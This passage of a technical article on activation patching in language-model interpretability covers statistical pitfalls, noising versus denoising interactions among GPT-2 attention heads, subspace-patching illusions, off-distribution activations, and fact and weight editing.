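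The same problem weakens the main patching result in the speech study. Peng and Nuchged patched the layer at which the answer words were easiest to read directly from the last position's vector, a rule that favours late layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, about two layers remained after the patched one. Every average shift had the predicted sign, and the shifts in the two directions were nearly equal and opposite. A patch that copies most of the source output would produce this pattern automatically, because each shift would be close to the source score minus the target score.

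A large shift of this kind may not change the answer. DeSTA2.5, another model in the study, labeled every recording a statement unless the prompt described the intonation in words. Patching between questions and statements shifted its log-odds by more than 7 in each direction, but even copying the entire output for a spoken question would still make the model answer "statement".

Sweeping all layers makes late effects easier to interpret. The earliest layer at which the patch works is more informative about the model than the highest point of the curve. Experimenters can also leave the last position unpatched, as Zhang and colleagues do, so that information from the patch must pass through attention to affect the prediction.

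A patch that is bound to succeed is useful for checking null results. For GPT-OSS-20B, Li and colleagues patched the last position at layer 20 of 24 and found almost no effect. They conclude that the model represents the requirement there but doesn't use it. But they don't report the source run's score, so there may have been little difference to transfer. Patching the same position after the final layer would show the full difference. If that difference were large, the null result at layer 20 would be informative. If this patch also had almost no effect, either the two prompts would have nearly the same score at that position or the code would be faulty.

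### Intervals over pairs

All answers sampled from one patched run share the same two prompts. If that pair is easy, all the answers will make the patch look good. Sampling more answers improves the estimate for that pair but gives no information about other pairs.

With *n* pairs and *m* answers per pair, the variance of the average success rate is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

*B* is the variance of the true success rates between pairs, and *W* is the average variance of single answers within a pair. Only the second term shrinks when *m* grows. Suppose the pairs' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so *B* is 0.04, and *W* is 0.20:

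| Pairs | Answers per pair | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 9.1 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.3 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same five pairs barely reduces the error, while spreading 100 answers over 50 pairs nearly halves it. In Ma and Rui's rhyming study, treating the 100 lines from five pairs as independent would narrow the 95% interval from 30 percentage points to about 19.

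A bootstrap can account for this. The experimenter draws pairs at random with replacement, keeps all the answers that belong to each drawn pair, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. Rana does this for the behavioural results, which come from 40,000 answers to 2,500 prompts. The first version of the paper resampled single answers instead. With only five pairs, even the correct bootstrap is unreliable, so it is better to show the result for each pair.

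Pairs can also depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues run each sentence pair in both directions and reuse nouns across pairs, so they group cases that share nouns and calculate most of their intervals over these groups. The question and statement recordings in the speech study come from 72 speakers but cover only three sentence pairs. An interval that treats the 214 pairs of recordings as independent may describe new speakers reading the same sentences, but it can't show how the result would vary with other sentences. One of the three pairs also changes a word, from "We live in Ealing" to "You live in Ealing?", so a patch could carry information about the word as well as the intonation.

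The mix of pairs can even reverse the sign of an average effect. When Rana's model disobeyed a ban on a word, patching in the vector from the run without the ban lowered the word's average probability in the last layers. Rana concludes that these layers carry the ban's effect in opposite directions in successes and failures. But the patched sample gave equal weight to five ranges of the word's original probability, whereas 70% of failures fall in the highest range. In that range, the word's average probability was 0.94 without the ban and 0.86 with it, so patching after the final layer would raise the average by about 0.08.

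### Confirming the best layer on fresh pairs

An experimenter who sweeps many layers and reports the best one will usually overstate its effect. Suppose the experimenter tests each of a model's 32 layers with the same 20 pairs. No layer carries the information, but pasting in a foreign vector produces the source answer by chance 10% of the time.

The expected result at each layer is 2 switches out of 20. The probability that a particular layer reaches 5 or more is only 4.3%. But with 32 layers, the probability that at least one does so is

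1 − (1 − 0.043)³² ≈ 0.76

On average, the best layer would score about 26%, more than twice the true rate, and an ordinary significance test on that layer alone would make the peak look like a real effect. This calculation treats the layers as independent. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which makes a false peak less likely but makes any that does appear look broader and more convincing.

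Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of pairs and measuring it on another. On 20 fresh pairs, the chosen layer again has an expected score of 10% and a 4.3% chance of reaching 25%. The fresh pairs need different words, because new samples from the old pairs would repeat whatever was unusual about those pairs. The same applies to choosing the best head, token position or score.

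Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure for their comparison of equal length and equal KL divergence. They selected one model and set of directions partly because of earlier results, then fixed the analysis and wrote new sentences before measuring anything on them. The 304 cases above are these new sentences, which they didn't pool with the old data. They ran the version without the two answers only after seeing the main result, so they label it a follow-up.

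Experimenters can also reduce the bias by choosing the layer without using the patching results. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to detect whether the requirement applied, and patched the layer where it was most accurate. But that choice can be nearly arbitrary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier reached 88.0% accuracy at both layer 7 and layer 20, and the paper reports patching only for layer 20. The null result there doesn't rule out an effect at layer 7.

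## Why a real effect may not belong to the patched site

An effect can pass every control patch, replicate on new pairs and still depend on more than the patched site. When an experimenter patches one attention head, later layers process the head's output together with everything that reaches them by other routes, including the outputs of the other heads in the same layer.

### What noising and denoising measure

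Vaidvanathan and colleagues separate these contributions with four runs, each scored by its logit difference:

| Run | Activation at the site | What reaches later layers by other routes |
|---|---|---|
| *C*, the clean run | Clean | Clean |
| *N*, noising | Corrupted | Clean |
| *D*, denoising | Clean | Corrupted |
| *K*, the corrupted run | Corrupted | Corrupted |

The runs give three quantities:

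denoising effect = *D* − *K*

noising effect = *C* − *N*

interaction = *C* − *D* − *N* + *K*

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that denoising measures only the effect that passes through the site, because every route around it still carries corrupted values. Noising measures that effect plus the interaction, which is how much the site's contribution depends on the rest of the network. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction.

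Suppose two heads in the same layer can each copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt, and either one is nearly enough for the right answer. The table compares them with two heads that only work together. All the numbers are invented, and the experimenter patches one head of each pair:

| | Heads that can replace each other | Heads that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | 4 | 4 |
| *N* | 3.5 | 0.5 |
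| *D* | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| *K* | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Interaction | −3 | 3 |

A replaceable head would rank near the bottom in an experiment that uses only noising, but near the top in one that uses only denoising. The rankings are reversed for heads that only work together.

The separate effects also don't add up to the total effect. In the first column, restoring the head alone raises the logit difference by 3.5, and so does restoring everything except the head, but restoring both raises it by only 4. The difference of −3 between the total and the sum comes from an interaction between the two parts and can't be attributed to either one alone.

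Denoising measures a site's effect with the surroundings held at their corrupted values. That setting is just as particular as holding them at their clean values, so the denoising effect should not be treated as the site's true effect. If both prompts are ordinary sentences, the experimenter can swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", and the old noising effect becomes the new denoising effect with its sign reversed.

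### When the two rankings agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
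| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Year completion | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Year completion | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Similar prompts keep the interaction small because it depends on two changes at once. One is the change in the site's activation between the prompts, and the other is the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

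|interaction| ≤ (size of the first change) × (size of the second change) × (maximum curvature)

The curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear. If the response is linear, the interaction is 0 however different the prompts are. Halving both changes reduces the bound to a quarter of its size, but reduces the site's own effect only to about half.

The number of changed words does not reliably predict these changes. In the year-completion pairs, the corrupted prompt replaces only the last two digits of the starting year with "01", yet the correlation is about as low as with three unrelated names.

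A rank correlation over all heads also gives the order of unimportant heads as much weight as the order of important ones. A low value could therefore come partly from many heads with effects near 0. But the important heads of GPT-2 small change places too. These are the average effects over 1,000 IOI pairs with unrelated names, where a positive number means that the head helps the right answer:

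| Head and role | Denoising effect (rank of 144) | Noising effect (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9, name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6, name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5, induction (helps to detect the repeated name) | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |
| 3.0, duplicate token (also detects the repeated name) | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) |
| 10.7, negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

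Head 9.6 copies the right name to the output, but when measured by noising, it appears to be one of the most harmful heads in the model. The negative name movers, such as head 10.7, may be part of the reason. Head 10.7 normally lowers the right answer's score, but raises it slightly once all three name movers have corrupted outputs. Noising 9.6 may therefore reduce 10.7's harmful effect by more than it reduces 9.6's direct contribution to the right answer.

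Interpretability benchmarks may not expose this problem. Some use transformers that a compiler has built from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction at any site, because the compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. A method that relies on single-site scores can do well on these models and still misrank heads in a trained model.

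### Why removing the interaction doesn't help

An experimenter who uses only denoising to try to remove the interaction will miss most of the heads in GPT-2 small that detect the repeated name. Nine of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit detect the repeated name or support that detection. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 ranks in the top 26 by denoising.

The loss occurs because the corrupted prompt names three other people. Restoring one detection head gives the later heads a signal about which name to avoid, but the prompt contains no "Mary" for them to copy.

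Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interaction but also makes patching miss some heads. With swapped names, noising and denoising rank the heads nearly the same way, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26. These heads contribute to the answer almost entirely through the interaction, so a prompt pair that suppresses it hides them.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting the interaction. An interaction close to 0 means that noising and denoising agree about the site, while a large one means that the effect holds only for the surroundings in which the experimenter measured it. An experimenter who has already noised a site needs only one more patched run to measure the interaction.

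### Backup heads

The backup name movers show how much we can miss by measuring each head with a single number. To find them, Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers and selected the heads whose direct effect on the logit difference then passed a threshold of 2%, excluding heads in other known groups. This gave eight heads, four of which behaved like name movers.

Those four heads all have a negative interaction, as expected of heads that can replace each other. They rank 4th to 12th by denoising and 15th to 128th by noising. These results could mean that they are backups for the name movers, which mask the four heads' importance in the intact model.

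Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by noising each backup head again when all three name movers already had corrupted outputs. The last column is the sum of the head's ordinary noising effect and its measured interaction with the name movers:

| Head | Behaves like a name mover | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Noising effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
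| 10.1 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | Yes | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four name-mover-like heads barely respond to the loss of the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 respond most, although the overall interaction is small for 10.2 and almost 0 for 11.2. A negative interaction therefore shows that something in the clean run reduces a head's contribution, but it doesn't identify the cause, and a head without a negative interaction may still act as a backup.

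These results weaken the simple account in which all the backup heads stand in for the name movers. They don't strictly contradict the earlier results, because Wang and colleagues disabled heads by substituting their average output over many prompts and measured each backup head's direct effect on the logits.

Finding such relationships requires patching heads together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Wang and colleagues could find the backup heads because they already suspected which group to disable.

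Measuring the effect of noising each head separately can't replace experiments that noise them together. Noising head 5.5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08 and noising head 8.6 lowers it by 1.21, but noising both lowers it by 1.79, less than the sum of the separate effects. Head 8.6 relies partly on the signal from head 5.5, so noising head 8.6 has a smaller effect once that signal is corrupted.

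Whole groups of heads can even switch from helping with the task to harming it, depending on whether other heads are noised. Noising the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised.

### Patching several layers at once

An experimenter may patch several neighbouring layers together if single layers have only small effects. The joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects. For year completion in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disabling the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.37 and disabling the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.52, but disabling both lowered it by 1.11.

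Zhang and Nanda examined this effect in the 2022 experiments on factual recall, which restored a window of neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, they restored each window jointly, then restored its layers one at a time and added up the effects. With the original noise and probability score, the joint peak was higher by these factors:

| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
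|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer plot had only a fairly weak peak, at layer 15. The more layers they restored together, the more pronounced the concentration looked.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from flowing between its layers, which patching one layer can't do. An important step may also require several layers working together.

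Part of the excess could come from using probability as the score, since probability isn't proportional to the logits. If only two answers are likely and three layers each add 1 to a logit difference of −6, their separate effects on the probability sum to 0.013, but restoring all three together raises it by 0.045. But Zhang and Nanda found that joint peaks were typically at least 20% higher than the summed single-layer peaks across their combinations of score, corruption and window size, so the use of probability is unlikely to explain the whole excess.

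A peak at layer 16 in a plot with windows of five layers means that layers 14 to 18 have a large effect together, though layer 16 alone may not. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

### A direction that matters only when patched

An experimenter can also patch less than a whole activation. If a model stores a property along one direction of a vector, replacing only the component along that direction should change the property and leave the rest of the vector intact. For a direction *v* of length 1, the patched vector is

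patched = target + (*s* − *t*)*v*

where *s* and *t* are the components of the source and target vectors along *v*.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can switch the answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. It turns the number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and calculates its output as twice the second value plus the third:

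- The first value varies with the input, but the output ignores it.
- The second value would affect the output, but it is always 0.
- The third value carries *x* to the output.

Take 5 as the source input and 1 as the target input. The source vector is (5, 0, 5) and the target vector is (1, 0, 1). The experimenter patches along the diagonal between the first two values, (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The component along this direction is 5/√2 in the source vector and 1/√2 in the target vector, so the difference is 4/√2. All of it comes from the first value, which the output ignores.
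2. The patch adds this difference along the diagonal, which raises both the first and the second value by 2. The patched vector is (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the source output.

The patch succeeds completely although it doesn't touch the value that carries the information. It uses variation in an unused value to switch on a normally inactive one. Replacing either or both of the first two values with their source values would leave the output at 1, because the second value is 0 in both runs.

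MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP projects 3,072 hidden values down to a vector of 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. The values along those dimensions can still differ between prompts, as the first value does in the small network.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in IOI sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, so "Mary" is the right answer to both. A patch that moves only the information about the order should make the model output the name in the wrong position, "John". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output.

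One search covered the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task. The other covered the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the original logit difference each patch removed (100% is a tie on average) and how often the model switched to "John":

| What they patched at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
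|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, the same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, the same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the unused part eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction has neither problem, which supports the claim that it encodes the order of the names.

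Testing on new pairs would not have revealed the difference. Makelov and colleagues evaluated the directions on names, objects, places and templates not used in training, and the MLP direction still worked. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch can't be evidence that the patched layer has learned about them.

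### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that real representations often extend into directions that later weights ignore, because nothing forces the variation that inputs cause in activations to avoid those directions. A faithful direction may therefore also lose much of its effect when an experimenter removes its unused part.

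They show this with the third value of the small network, which does carry the information. After they remove its unused part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider right.

This calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original implementation does, restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss even larger. But the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, and 2.6 without it. Because the network has a single output, only one direction affects it, and any direction points along that one once its unused part is removed. The test therefore can't separate the two cases in this network, with or without rescaling.

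Wu and colleagues also consider switching 4.2% of answers a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 small solves 91.6% of the original prompts and their own studies often reach much higher switch rates, in one case around 85%. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it can't switch the answer by itself.

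Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about whether it reveals a representation in the model or creates one. The comparison with the whole MLP activation is stronger evidence about localisation than the test with the unused part. If the layer normally supplied the order of the names, replacing its entire activation should have moved the answer towards "John". Two directions could in principle carry the order and cancel each other, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, and the result with random weights makes it a poor explanation of why such patches work.

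### Activations outside the usual range

The patched vector (3, 2, 1) can't occur naturally in the small network, because the second value is always 0 in ordinary runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce vectors outside the range that a model normally computes.

They give a geometric reason to expect such vectors. Suppose a model's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The source vector is (1, 0) and the target vector is (0, 1), so both lie on the edge. Replacing only the target's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Patching single coordinates will eventually produce such a vector unless the activations fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

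Grant and colleagues then tested three methods that change activations: shifting them along the average difference between two groups, reconstructing them with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. With all three, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

They stress that this doesn't make the results of those methods wrong. If a change has no effect on later layers, it doesn't undermine a claim about the output. A change is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or alters behaviour that the experimenter didn't measure. Whether a patch is misleading can therefore depend on the claim it is used to support.

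Copying a whole activation is safer because the model computed that vector in the source run, but the vector may still be inconsistent with the other activations in the patched run.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, automates a check for unusual activations. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs, then measures the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from their mean, which accounts for how much the values normally vary and vary together. By default, it flags distances above 2. If a flagged patch produces at least 10% of the original difference in score, the library marks the patch as probably spurious.

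A distance threshold of 2 would flag almost everything unless the code corrects for the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activations with 768 dimensions, an ordinary vector's distance from the mean is typically about √768, or 28. It would be better to compare the patched activation's distance with those of ordinary activations that weren't used to fit the mean. The size of the effect can't show that it is spurious either, because a patch that carries the right information should also have a large effect.

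### Editing a fact where the model may not store it

Even when a patch identifies a site that the model normally uses, it doesn't identify the weights that computed the information there. For example, when a prompt asks which city a landmark is in, MLPs at the landmark's tokens may compute "Paris" before an attention head copies it to the last token. Patching the last token will then change the answer, although the relevant knowledge is in the weights of those earlier MLPs.

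Changing the weights directly may look like a way to settle the matter. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* first traced facts to certain MLP layers and then changed facts by editing an MLP's output weights. The edit adds a product of two vectors to the weight matrix *W*:

new *W* = *W* + *ab*ᵀ

When the MLP's hidden activation is *x*, the edited layer adds (*b*·*x*)*a* to its usual output. The vector *b* is set so that *b*·*x* is large for the subject, and *a* is set so that the addition produces the new answer.

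If patching finds the layers that store a fact, edits there should work better than edits elsewhere. But according to Makelov and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits can also succeed in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer held the original fact.

The formula makes this less surprising. The edit adds a new response to the subject, which can override the old answer wherever it came from. The layer only has to receive something that identifies the subject and be able to influence the output.

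Makelov and colleagues connect this to their misleading directions. For many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they found a change along one direction of the hidden activation that closely matched the weight edit. They scored each change by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's original weights ignore, every score was below 0.001. The match therefore depended on that part, so the edits may work by opening a normally inactive path through the layer.

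### Moving weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* tests weights more directly. It uses two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. Both receive the same prompt. The experimenter moves the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model and lets the base model compute everything from there.

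The score works like recovery, with the base model as the target run and the trained model as the source run. It uses the similarity between an internal vector and a direction that represents the instruction in the trained model, rather than a logit difference. For comparison, the study also moved single activations between the models and scored them the same way.

For an instruction to answer in capital letters, moving activations in Llama-3.2-3B highlighted attention heads in the middle layers, while moving weights highlighted neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early-layer neurons recovered considerably more.

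The study concludes that the early neurons are candidate sources of the instruction signal and that the middle heads gather it and pass it on. As a further check, it traced which neurons supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average, the weight transplants had also identified about 51% of the traced neurons for the capital-letters task and about 35% across all six tasks.

However, the comparison is biased towards early layers. A transplanted component receives its input from the base model, just as the activations around a denoised site come from the corrupted run. If a head in a middle layer has learned to respond to a signal that only the trained model's early neurons produce, transplanting it alone will appear to have no effect. The method also moves all of a neuron's weights but only two of a head's four weight matrices, because some heads share the other two. This could make heads look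 less important.

A transplant between the two models can reveal only what the further training changed. Weights that both models share have no measurable effect in a transplant, even if the model needs them to follow the instruction. The paper therefore limits its claims about sources to the difference between the paired models.

An experimenter could test for the bias towards early layers by transplanting a middle head together with the early neurons that feed into it. If transplanting both recovers more than the sum of their separate effects, the head's own weights contribute to the behaviour.
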